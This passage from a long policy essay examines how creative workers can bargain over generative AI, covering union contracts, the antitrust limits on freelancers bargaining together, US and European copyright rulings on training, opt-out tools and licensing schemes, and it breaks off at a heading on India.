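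Animators are more exposed, since image and video generators can produce the drawings. The Animation Guild, which represents artists at many big Hollywood animation studios, approved a contract in 2024 that lets studios require artists to use generative AI. Artists get notice and can ask to discuss alternatives, but unlike screenwriters, they can't refuse. About three quarters of those who voted supported the deal, although several members of the union's negotiating committee had opposed it because of the AI terms.

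### Video games and newsrooms

Video game performers were on strike for almost eleven months before reaching a deal on AI in 2025. Their contract requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a company could keep generating new lines in the voices of striking performers. Because AI can weaken strikes, the main source of a union's power, other unions will probably need a similar right.

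The deal covers people who perform voices and movements. Most of the artists who design the characters have no union contract, even when they work on the same game.

Journalists have tended to bargain one employer at a time. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* reports strong protections in several of the union's contracts with online media companies. At the New York Times, a union representing nearly 1,500 staff opened the latest talks by demanding protection against misuse of AI and a guarantee that union members would continue to fill union jobs, according to its parent organisation, the CWA. The second demand is potentially stronger because it concerns who does the work rather than which tool they use.

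A contract can also give staff a remedy when an employer ignores it. In 2025, an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the required 60 days' notice. One of the tools published live summaries of political events, work reporters would normally do.

### Why freelancers can't copy Hollywood

Screenwriters can bargain together because American law treats them as the studios' employees. It treats most freelance illustrators, novelists and composers as separate businesses, and antitrust law forbids competing businesses from agreeing on prices.

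Suppose 200 illustrators agree to turn down any book cover that pays less than $1,500, and any contract that lets the publisher train AI on the picture. A court could treat the first promise as price-fixing and the second as an illegal boycott. Publishers could sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against people who fix prices. Each illustrator may refuse such contracts on her own, but the publisher can then offer the job to another illustrator.

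A good cause does not make price-fixing legal. In the 1980s, self-employed lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the fees were low and the lawyers said better pay would improve their clients' defence.

In 1945, a federal appeals court found that unions' exemption from antitrust law did not protect the Dramatists Guild's standard contract with theatre producers, because playwrights were not employees. Playwrights still normally keep their copyrights, while screenwriters usually give theirs up and get a union contract. A playwright can therefore refuse to license a play for AI training, but risks violating antitrust law by joining others to set a price. Screenwriters can safely negotiate a price together through their union, but usually can't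 refuse to license their scripts.

The law is unsettled on when independent contractors can bargain collectively. In 1968, the Supreme Court let a musicians' union set minimum prices for bandleaders, who were independent contractors, because they competed with the union's members for work. In 2022, a federal appeals court protected a strike by independent jockeys in Puerto Rico because their dispute was about pay for their labour. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement accepting that the labour exemption from antitrust law can cover independent contractors. The statement doesn't bind the courts, so a freelance illustrator who relies on it would be taking a legal risk that staff designers don't face.

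Professional associations mostly keep to activities that are clearly legal. The Authors Guild, which represents book authors but is not legally a union, welcomed the screenwriters' 2023 contract terms as a success for writers facing the same threat from AI. It can recommend contract clauses, lobby Congress and support lawsuits, but it can't negotiate a minimum advance with publishers on its members' behalf.

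### The European approach

The European Union faced a similar conflict and gave freelancers more room to bargain. A Dutch union had negotiated minimum fees for self-employed musicians who stood in for absent orchestra members. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such an agreement was exempt from competition law only if the musicians were self-employed in name but worked like employees.

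In 2022, the European Commission published guidelines on collective bargaining by "solo self-employed" people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. Under the guidelines, those whose position is comparable to that of employees may bargain collectively over working conditions, including pay. A person can qualify by earning at least half of their work income from a single client. An illustrator who earns €20,000 of her €35,000 work income from one publisher would qualify, since that is about 57 per cent. People who work alongside a client's employees or through a digital labour platform can also qualify.

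The Commission also promised not to act against freelancers who don't depend on a single client if they bargain collectively with a client much stronger than themselves. A client counts as strong if it has at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million. This would let illustrators bargain with a large publisher, for example. The guidelines also accept collective agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

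These guidelines would make an American illustrator with several large clients considerably safer, but only by removing a legal threat. They don't oblige a publisher to negotiate, and it may be able to manage without freelancers who refuse its terms, particularly if it has an image generator.

### What the PRO Act would change

About 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so most staff designers and copywriters aren't covered by contracts like Hollywood's. The Economic Policy Institute argued in November 2026 that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and which protections they need, but need unions to win those protections. The PRO Act would make it easier to form a union, penalise employers who retaliate, and stop them from permanently replacing strikers.

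It could also help some freelancers. The versions introduced so far count a freelancer as an employee under union law unless she works free of the client's control, does work outside the client's usual business, and has an independent trade of her own.

A freelancer who regularly illustrates for a magazine probably fails the second condition, because pictures are part of a magazine's usual business. She would then count as an employee and could join a union with the magazine's other illustrators, though the authorities would still have to decide who worked there often enough to vote. If she drew a logo for a bakery, she would meet all three conditions, and antitrust law would still stop her from setting prices with other logo designers.

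Some freelancers fear this kind of test more than they want its protection. California adopted a similar test for employment law in general in 2019, and some clients stopped hiring Californian writers to avoid the cost of treating them as staff. The state loosened the rules for writers, photographers and others within a year. The PRO Act's test should deter fewer clients because it applies only to union rights and would not by itself make clients pay payroll tax or sick leave. A magazine that wanted to avoid a union might still divide its commissions among more freelancers.

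The PRO Act has failed many times. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former chief lawyer of the AFL-CIO, says that Republicans have repeatedly blocked federal legislation to strengthen union rights and accuses President Trump of destroying the independence of the board that enforces them. The AFL-CIO has put a stronger PRO Act at the top of its agenda for the Congress that opens on 3 January, according to *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World. *AFL-CIO's Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that Republicans were still hostile when the federation's legislative director defended the bill before them on 3 December. Even if both houses passed the bill, the President could veto it.

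### Bargaining for a whole industry

Even with stronger unions at individual companies, a studio that signs the writers' contract may face competition from one that doesn't and can use AI however it likes. Sectoral bargaining would close this gap by having unions and several employers negotiate binding standards for every workplace in an industry or region, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. American labour law has not traditionally included it.

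The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, currently prevents states from creating their own bargaining systems for most private-sector employees. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, recommends that Congress lift this bar for bargaining with groups of employers over AI and related technologies. It also proposes industry standards boards, which are public bodies that set minimum terms for a sector instead of leaving them to negotiation. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* describes boards that would set pay floors and oversee the use of technology.

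States may be able to extend bargaining rights to freelancers without waiting for Congress. The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors, and the Economic Policy Institute notes that states have clear authority to legislate on bargaining for groups outside the act. Some states have done so for ride-hailing drivers. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress described Illinois as the third state in two years to adopt a new model of bargaining. A state could try something similar for illustrators or translators.

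It would also have to protect them from antitrust law. States can authorise agreements that would otherwise be illegal, but they must do so clearly and supervise the results themselves. Seattle let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the scheme was not protected from antitrust law, partly because the city was supervising it instead of the state.

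Illustrators would be much harder to organise than ride-hailing drivers. A few companies set the terms for nearly all ride-hailing, so a drivers' union knows whom to negotiate with. Illustrators work for publishers, games companies, advertising agencies, restaurants and private customers, many of them in other states. If Illinois set a minimum of $1,500 for a book cover, a Chicago publisher might hire an illustrator in Ohio instead.

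A pay floor could also speed up displacement. If an illustrator had been charging $300 for a brochure picture and a board raised the minimum to $500, the client would have more reason to use an image generator that costs a few cents. The higher fee would help only illustrators who still got commissions. To protect the others, a board would need rules on AI, such as requiring publishers to hire a person for every cover or to pay the full fee when someone reworks an AI draft. The screenwriters' rule on source material would be a good model.

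Some union supporters have doubts about national schemes for a different reason. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* asks how to stop negotiated minimums from becoming maximums, and what would happen under a government hostile to workers. It favors building up to industry-wide agreements by strengthening unions in individual workplaces. That approach suits newspapers and studios better than illustrators, most of whom have no shared workplace.

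Defenders of the present federal system also object. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026) argues that state measures such as industry councils are eroding the National Labor Relations Act. If courts agreed, the Roosevelt Institute's proposals would depend even more on Congress.

These reforms all cover relations between workers and the companies that hire them. If a publisher wants to train AI on covers it hired an illustrator to draw, a union or a board could demand payment because the publisher is her client. But a developer that scraped the same covers from a bookshop's website has never hired her and needs nothing more from her, so she can't go on strike against it. Any claim she has against the developer must come from copyright law.

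## Permission to train on creative work

Copyright is the main legal recourse creative workers have against developers that never hired them, but Acemoglu and colleagues think the law dates from an earlier era and offers little protection. Three paragraphs of their 2026 paper discuss "expertise theft", a term they also apply to firms that train AI on their own employees' work. They say developers scrape creators' work, recombine it statistically and sell access to the result, while creators get neither money nor control. Although they do not call all AI training theft, they reject the view that creators should get nothing when machines learn from their work and could end up competing with them. They think the AI industry now takes that view for granted.

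They compare the situation to the Napster era. Napster let people swap music files for free until American courts forced it to stop in 2001. In both cases, technology changed faster than the law, and this hurt creators. The comparison is less helpful for designing a remedy. Napster's users exchanged whole songs, so a record company could search for its own recordings and prove that people were copying them. An illustrator can't search an image generator for her drawings the same way, because the finished model consists of numbers.

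The economists want legal frameworks that support workers' "ownership of their capabilities and creative output". They expect this to give workers more control over how others use their expertise and to preserve the incentive to acquire it. Owning creative output sounds like copyright, but owning capabilities would be new. A law that gave an illustrator rights over her way of drawing might let her sue a young admirer as well as an AI company. The passage also leaves several practical questions open:

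- whether developers need permission first (opt-in) or may train until someone objects (opt-out)
- whether the right belongs to the person who made the work or to whoever owns the copyright
- what happens to models that developers have already trained
- who checks that developers comply, and who punishes those that don't

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no special rule for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that allows some copying without permission. A court weighs four factors:

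- the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of serving the same purpose as the original
- the kind of work, since imaginative works get more protection than factual ones
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Three rulings dominate the debate about AI. Federal trial judges in San Francisco issued two of them in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books used to train the company's Claude models, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which concerned a search engine for lawyers. The table shows which side each factor favoured, though judges don't simply count how many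 factors each side wins.

| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Copyright owner |
| Kind of work | Copyright owners | Copyright owners | Developer, slightly |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Copyright owner |
| Market effect | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Copyright owner |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

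In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic had obtained the books. He found that training on the books and scanning printed books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*.

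The authors therefore had a strong claim over the piracy but not over the training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy a novel second-hand for $5, scan it and train on it. The novelist would have no right to refuse and would earn nothing, since authors don't get royalties on second-hand sales.

### Market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria agreed in *Kadrey* that training was highly transformative, but he took a very different view of the market. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed that it could produce no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria considered this circular, because a copyright owner could say the same about any unpaid use, including a fair one.

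Chhabria was much more worried about a harm the authors had barely mentioned, which he called market dilution. Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*, another law firm's summary, quotes his concern that language models "enable the rapid generation of countless works that compete with the originals". These works could harm authors even if they copied nothing. Meta won because the case contained no evidence of such harm, but Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to succeed. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge's position is that training is usually not fair use.

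Chhabria's market dilution theory would make displacement part of the legal case against unpaid use. In an ordinary copyright case, a copywriter's lost clients count only if the new text copies hers. Under his theory, her lost income would be a reason to find the training unlawful even if all of the model's output was original.

It could be hard to prove how many sales authors lost because a model was trained on their books. Suppose readers buy 10,000 new romance novels a month from human authors. A developer trains a model on thousands of recent romances, AI-written novels appear, and the human authors' sales fall to 7,000. Suppose a model trained only on novels whose copyright has expired would have reduced sales to 9,000. Training on the recent books then accounts for 2,000 of the 3,000 lost sales, and the developer would presumably argue that the court should ignore the other 1,000. But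 nobody can observe the second model's effect unless someone builds it.

The stock-image study described earlier, which found a 28 per cent fall in sales of images made without AI, is close to the kind of evidence the *Kadrey* authors lacked. But it measures the combined effect of many generators, and can't show how much smaller the fall would have been if developers had trained them only on licensed pictures.

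Chhabria thought dilution would affect some authors more than others. Readers who want a book by a famous novelist will still look for her name, but an unknown novelist may never find readers among thousands of AI-written books. By the same logic, stock photographers and writers of routine commercial text should have some of the strongest claims, since their customers rarely care who made the work. But a staff copywriter couldn't bring such a claim, because her employer normally owns what she writes.

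Winning might not bring her lost work back either. A developer that lost in court could buy licences for the same books and release an equally capable model. Novelists who sold licences would have some money to offset their lost sales, but AI-written novels would still compete with theirs.

#### Does copyright protect anyone from competition?

Alsup had already rejected a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause an explosion of competing works. Sag (2026), a law professor at Emory University, makes the same objection in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. He argues that copyright protects expression and doesn't protect markets from competition. A new detective novel may take readers from an older one without infringing its copyright, and Sag sees no reason to treat a novel written with AI differently.

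Chhabria answered that the comparison with schoolchildren ignores scale. A child who learns from books may write a few of her own, whereas one person with a language model can produce a great many with hardly any effort. Suing over a competing novel also differs from suing over the copies a developer made to train the model. The developer did copy the books, and the court has to decide whether to excuse the copying. The fourth factor refers to the effect of the use on the market for the work, and those words don't obviously exclude competition from original works. But no earlier case had used them quite this way, so the objection can't be dismissed as a misunderstanding.

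Other judges do not have to follow Chhabria's remarks on dilution, which were not needed to decide the case that Meta won. Sag adds that the two sides had not properly argued dilution before Chhabria. The US Copyright Office also supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

The Department of Justice sided with AI developers in September 2026, telling the judge in the New York Times' case against OpenAI that training is fair use and that market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory. The judge can ignore the intervention, which Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, calls highly unusual. Book publishers have made dilution central to two lawsuits filed in 2026, one against Meta and one against Google, so other courts may soon have to decide whether to accept the theory.

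### The first appeal and the cases still to come

The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions were free for anyone to copy. To train the system, ROSS hired a company that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, whose editors write short summaries called headnotes.

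In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a direct competitor, and the court held that this was not fair use, even though ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the judges looked beyond the training to the finished product, which helped people find relevant law just as Westlaw did. ROSS could have written its questions from the free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

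This reasoning could help a stock photo agency if a developer trained a generator on its pictures to sell stock images, because the purpose and customers would be much the same. It would be less help to a novelist suing the developer of a general chatbot, which people also use to write emails and fix computer code. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Still, copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

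Not every authors' group welcomed the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. Authors rely on fair use when they quote other people's books, and some researchers need it to analyse large collections of text.

The next important rulings may come from two cases about generative models. In the New York Times' case, both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in October arguing that training isn't transformative and that developers can already buy licences in a healthy market. Such a market would weaken Chhabria's point about circularity, since the owners would be losing actual sales. The trial judge in *ROSS* had also recognised a potential market for training licences, which plaintiffs in other cases find very useful,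 according to Klehr Harrison's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*.

In the other case, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At one hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to treating AI "mash-ups" of lyrics as fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). On 30 October, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the outputs at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A few days later, a California judge dismissed separate claims by music publishers over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

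An American illustrator cannot yet be sure whether a developer needs her permission to train on her work. In most early rulings, courts have sided with developers on the purpose of training a general model, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

### The European Union's opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to do so. For works on the internet, the reservation should be machine-readable. Universities, libraries and similar bodies have a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders can't opt out of.

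The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the material they trained on. These requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU intends the rules to cover any model sold there, even if the developer trained it elsewhere.

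German courts have started to define the limits of the mining exception. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of image links and captions. The Hamburg court considered the copying to be text and data mining, according to *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), an overview by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The stock agency that displayed the picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use. In December 2025, a higher court ruled that a ban in ordinary English wasn't enough, because software couldn't reliably read it in 2021, when LAION made the copy.

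In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover storing them there. OpenAI appealed. The reasoning helps people whose work a model has memorised, which mostly happens with short texts that appear on many websites. An illustrator would struggle to use it if an image generator had learned from their drawings without memorising them.

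### Britain after the 2026 report

British law lets people mine works for non-commercial research, but has no exception for commercial training. In December 2024, the government proposed to add one with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, writers and the creative industries campaigned fiercely against it. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option, but did not choose a replacement or promise early legislation. The TUC argues that the law already requires permission and wants ministers to confirm this.

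Even a clear confirmation would apply only to copying in Britain. Getty Images, a large photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, ruling that Stability's image generator was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store any pictures. Getty appealed. If the ruling stands, a company could train on British illustrators' work abroad, where the law may allow it, and sell the finished model in Britain.

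### One illustrator opts out

Suppose an illustrator in Lisbon doesn't want any company to train AI on the drawings on her website. EU law gives her the right to object, but she has to do so in a form that the developers' software can read.

An artist who wants to keep her work out of AI training can start with robots.txt, a file that automated programs are supposed to read before they copy a website. In it, she can name individual programs, known as crawlers, and tell each not to copy her site. OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot, but she also needs to know about dozens of others and add new ones as they appear. If her portfolio is on a platform that doesn't let users edit this file, she depends on the platform to do it for her.

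The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it and copy every page. The TUC reports that companies scraping the web don't consistently respect such restrictions. The file also applies only to her own web address, so it doesn't cover copies of her drawings on other sites. If each of the 300 drawings also appears in four other places, such as a publisher's catalogue, an online bookshop, a social network and a fan's blog, the file covers only a fifth of the 1,500 copies online.

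To protect the other copies, she could add metadata, which is information stored inside an image file. A standard field lets her state that nobody may use the picture for data mining. The statement is meant to stay with the drawing, but many websites remove metadata from uploaded pictures, and screenshots don't include it.

She could also enter her work in a registry, a central list for developers to check before training. This is the most promising method, because software can compare pictures and recognise a drawing on a fan's blog even without its metadata. But the software may miss a cropped or recoloured version, and the registry protects her only from developers who consult it. Spawning, a start-up, built such a registry, but EU law does not require developers to use it. In 2024, OpenAI promised a tool that would let creators identify their works and choose how the company used them.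 The tool was due by 2025 but missed that deadline.

None of this affects models already trained on her drawings. Deleting a picture from a dataset does not change a finished model. Researchers are working on ways to make models "unlearn" particular material, but the only sure method is to retrain without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. The TUC's proposed right to removal applies to datasets, so it would affect future models more than existing ones.

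She also can't easily find out whether any of her efforts worked. Under the Commission's template for the AI Act, a large developer has to list the 10% of scraped websites from which it took the most material. Her website, with its 300 drawings, is unlikely to be on that list. Even if the online bookshop is listed, she won't know whether the developer copied the page with her book cover.

An opt-out can work better for a large newspaper than for a freelancer. The newspaper controls its website, employs people who can block new crawlers and check server records, and can afford to sue. The TUC's complaint that the system requires advanced knowledge of copyright law and data management applies much more to freelancers. An illustrator who has sold her copyright may not be able to opt out at all, since the EU gives that right to the rights holder.

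### The same illustrator under an opt-in rule

Under the rule the TUC wants, an artist would not need to do anything to keep her drawings out of commercial AI training. A company that found one on a fan's blog, with no name or metadata attached, could not use it for commercial training until it had traced her and got her agreement. The rule would protect copies anywhere on the internet, including those she didn't know about.

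If a developer did contact her, it would have to explain what it planned to do and get her express and freely given consent. The TUC's rule requires consent from creative workers as well as rights holders, so a publisher that had bought her copyright could not give permission on its own. This requirement adds significantly to copyright, and it's the only version of opt-in that would let a staff reporter refuse.

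Her consent might not be very free in practice. A publisher could offer her $1,500 to illustrate a book cover on condition that she agreed to AI training, and she might need the money. The TUC proposes that such permissions appear in a separate clause in plain language, and that courts should not treat old contracts that transferred all rights as consent to training. These measures would stop companies from hiding the permission or claiming afterwards that she had given it, but they wouldn't give her the bargaining power to refuse.

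Opt-in also would not stop a developer willing to break the law, or show an illustrator which existing models had used her work. She would still need disclosure, so the TUC asks developers to keep clear logs of what material they collected, how they processed it and on what legal basis. It also wants fines or fixed damages when companies fail to remove work on request. With fixed damages, the illustrator would not have to prove how much money a model earned from one drawing, which is probably impossible.

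Another approach is to make the developer prove that it did not use the illustrator's work. In December 2025, French senators proposed a law like this, under which a court would presume that a developer had used a work if there were signs that it had. A developer with good records could easily clear itself. Without such a rule or detailed logs, the illustrator could seldom enforce the strong right that opt-in would give her.

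#### What permission would cost

Asking for permission takes time as well as money. Suppose a start-up wants to train an image generator on 10 million pictures by 500,000 artists, and it takes half an hour of staff time to find each artist and agree terms. That is 250,000 hours, or about 140 people working full-time for a year, before the company pays for any pictures. A larger company could afford this more easily. It might also avoid most of the work if it owns a social network or stock image library, because it can write AI training into the terms its users accept.

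The Department of Justice emphasises this problem, warning that only the largest companies could pay for licences, which would leave them with an "oligopoly". Albanese notes that the department took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. The department's prediction about competition is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily mean that training should be free. A government could exempt small firms, for instance, or let one organisation license the work of many artists at once.

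Small developers can also use works that need no individual permission. In 2025, a team led by the non-profit research group EleutherAI released an eight-terabyte collection of text that was out of copyright or available under open licences. The team used it to train a model that performed about as well as Meta's then two-year-old Llama 2 model of the same size. A small group can therefore build a useful model without taking protected work, but it may lag behind competitors that also train on protected work.

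How much an opt-in rule would restrict research depends on how a government writes it. The TUC asks for opt-in only for commercial mining and training, so a university studying how newspapers write about migration could continue under the British research exception. The rule is harder to write when companies use something researchers have made. Stability AI, for example, trained its image generator on pictures linked in a dataset from LAION, a non-profit. If the research exception covered both the dataset and the company's training, companies could avoid opt-in by paying a non-profit to collect the pictures. But many university projects with industry partners would need permission from every rights holder if the exception excluded any work involving a company.

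### The case for training without permission

The developers' most persuasive argument is that they copy a whole text so a model can learn statistical patterns in language, not to give readers that text. Sag calls this a "non-expressive" use. American courts have excused copying for search engines and plagiarism detectors on similar grounds. Copyright has never covered knowledge such as how detective stories work, so a student can learn this from a library book without owing the author anything.

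EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that letting rights holders control learning would threaten freedom of expression. For example, a publisher could prevent a historian from using software to compare every novel published in a decade. Sag's other main argument is that licensing enough material would be impractical. Music licensing bodies can handle millions of works, but the largest models need material from billions. Sag thinks the licensing deals in the news cover a tiny fraction of that material, and doubts that a market could ever supply the rest.

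Developers also point to the benefits. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* mentions scientific discovery, health care and people learning new skills. The Department of Justice adds that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries with weaker copyright enforcement. These are reasons to want AI companies to have the material, but not reasons why creators should supply it for nothing when chip makers and electricity companies get paid.

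Creators usually respond by appealing to consent, credit and compensation. On consent, they object to the comparison with a student. An illustrator who puts drawings online expects people to look at them and perhaps learn from them, as she learned from others' work. She does not expect a company to copy them all into a product that could compete with her for every commission at once. This is Chhabria's point about scale, and it is the best reply to the argument from learning. This reply is much stronger against an image generator than against a historian's software, which suggests the law should treat the two differently.

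Credit gets less attention in the lawsuits. When a magazine prints an illustrator's name beside her picture, art directors who like it can find her and offer her work. An image generator trained on the same picture doesn't lead them to her. The TUC wants clear and consistent attribution when technology companies use people's work, and a right to be named that workers can't sign away. But no developer can sensibly list the millions of pictures that influenced an output. Credit is more realistic when an AI search tool quotes a particular article, or when someone asks a generator to imitate a named artist.

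The dispute over compensation depends on how much each work is worth to a developer. In the music case, Anthropic says it trained Claude on lyrics along with billions of other works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also says it has no particular need for these publishers' lyrics. The publishers reply that this defeats its defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They argue that if the company didn't need the lyrics, it could have left them out or asked permission. The appeals court's line in *ROSS* about ease and necessity supports their argument.

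The publishers' reply is effective against a developer that could easily do without one catalogue, but weaker against the claim that a model can't do without an enormous amount of text. A single drawing may add almost nothing to an image generator, so a developer can easily replace any one illustrator who demands payment, even though it could not build the generator without drawings from illustrators as a group.

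## Payment for training: licences, levies and the sums involved

An illustrator negotiating alone has little bargaining power because a developer can do without any one portfolio. Illustrators could instead license their work as a group, or a government could set the price. The table compares four ways of paying for training.

| Method | Who pays | On what base | Who collects | What sets each share |
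|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | The developer that wants the work | A negotiated price | The rights holder | The contract |
| Collective licence | Any developer that buys it | A fee, a share of revenue, or both | A collecting society | The society's rules |
| Compulsory licence | Every developer that trains on protected work | A rate fixed under the law | A body named in the law | The law or that body's rules |
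| Levy | Every AI company the law covers | Revenue, or something else that is easy to measure | A public authority | The law |

A compulsory licence gives the developer permission in return for payment, so the rights holder can't refuse. A levy is only a charge, and a government could combine it with a right to object.

### Deals between publishers and developers

In November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train AI, which they could decline. The buyer, which news reports identified as Microsoft, was paying $5,000 a title, and HarperCollins kept half. News publishers have sold much larger deals. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year to use its journalism in Amazon products and to train models.

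These deals suit companies with big catalogues. A freelance illustrator's 300 drawings might be worth a few dollars to a developer, less than it would cost either side to review the contract. Legal uncertainty also holds prices down, since a developer that expects to win in court has little reason to pay for permission.

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose to deal with the uncertainty by giving copyright holders a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training, on top of their existing rights. Congress would presumably also have to limit the fair use defence, or developers would raise it against the new right too. The market would set the price, which Pasquale and colleagues expect to be reasonable because AI can learn from so many sources. But that abundance could also push the price close to zero.

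### Why similar works sell cheaply

In *Market Design for AI*, Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that strong individual rights would underpay creators. In the model, each work is an imperfect estimate of the best response to a user's request, and more accurate estimates take more effort. Works on similar subjects overlap, so an illustrator who sells her drawings of Lisbon trams also sells some of the information in the next illustrator's tram drawings. Each sale lowers the value of everyone else's work. This happens even if finding artists and signing contracts costs nothing.

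A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer averages the work of N equally good creators, each with a precision of 1, and the correlation between any two creators' errors is ρ. The precision of the average is:

K = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the hundredth creator raises precision from 99 to 100 and contributes as much as anyone else. If ρ = 0.5, she raises it from 1.98 to about 1.9802. She adds about 0.0002, while the average contribution across all hundred creators is about 0.02. In this second case, if the value to the developer is proportional to precision and the developer pays each creator only for what she adds to the rest, it pays about 1 per cent of what their combined work is worth.

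Farboodi and colleagues also find an "originality penalty". AI learns most easily from representative work, so creators have a reason to produce more of the same. This part of the model fits answers to programming questions, which may have a best answer, better than it fits poems, which aren't attempts at a single correct poem. The model also assumes only one AI company is buying. With several, an illustrator could sell the same drawings more than once, although each buyer could still manage without her.

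Farboodi and colleagues' solution is a data intermediary, an organisation that coordinates creators' decisions to sell and divides the royalties among them. In the simplified example, it would offer all 100 portfolios together, so the developer would have to compare having them all with having none. Unions work on the same logic. Farboodi and colleagues describe their market design as preliminary. An American intermediary that set prices for freelancers would also face the antitrust problem that stops freelancers from bargaining together.

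### Collective licences

STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched a collective licence for AI training in September 2025. Developers pay licence fees and a share of their revenue, and they must use software intended to trace which songs influenced an output. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. One small customer doesn't show that the largest developers would pay on these terms, particularly while they are arguing in court that they owe nothing.

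GEMA, the German music rights society that sued OpenAI over song lyrics, proposed a licence in 2024 that would cost AI companies 30 per cent of the net income from their generative systems. The proposed rate covers music alone. If illustrators, novelists and photographers each charged the same rate, an AI company would owe 120 per cent of that income.

In 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for a text licence aimed at authors and publishers who can't negotiate deals themselves. A collecting society normally needs its members' authority to license their work, so a developer that buys a licence may still lack permission from everyone who never joined. Nordic countries partly solve this through extended collective licensing. Once a society represents enough creators in a field, the law lets it license other creators' work too, though non-members can usually opt out.

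### India's compulsory licence

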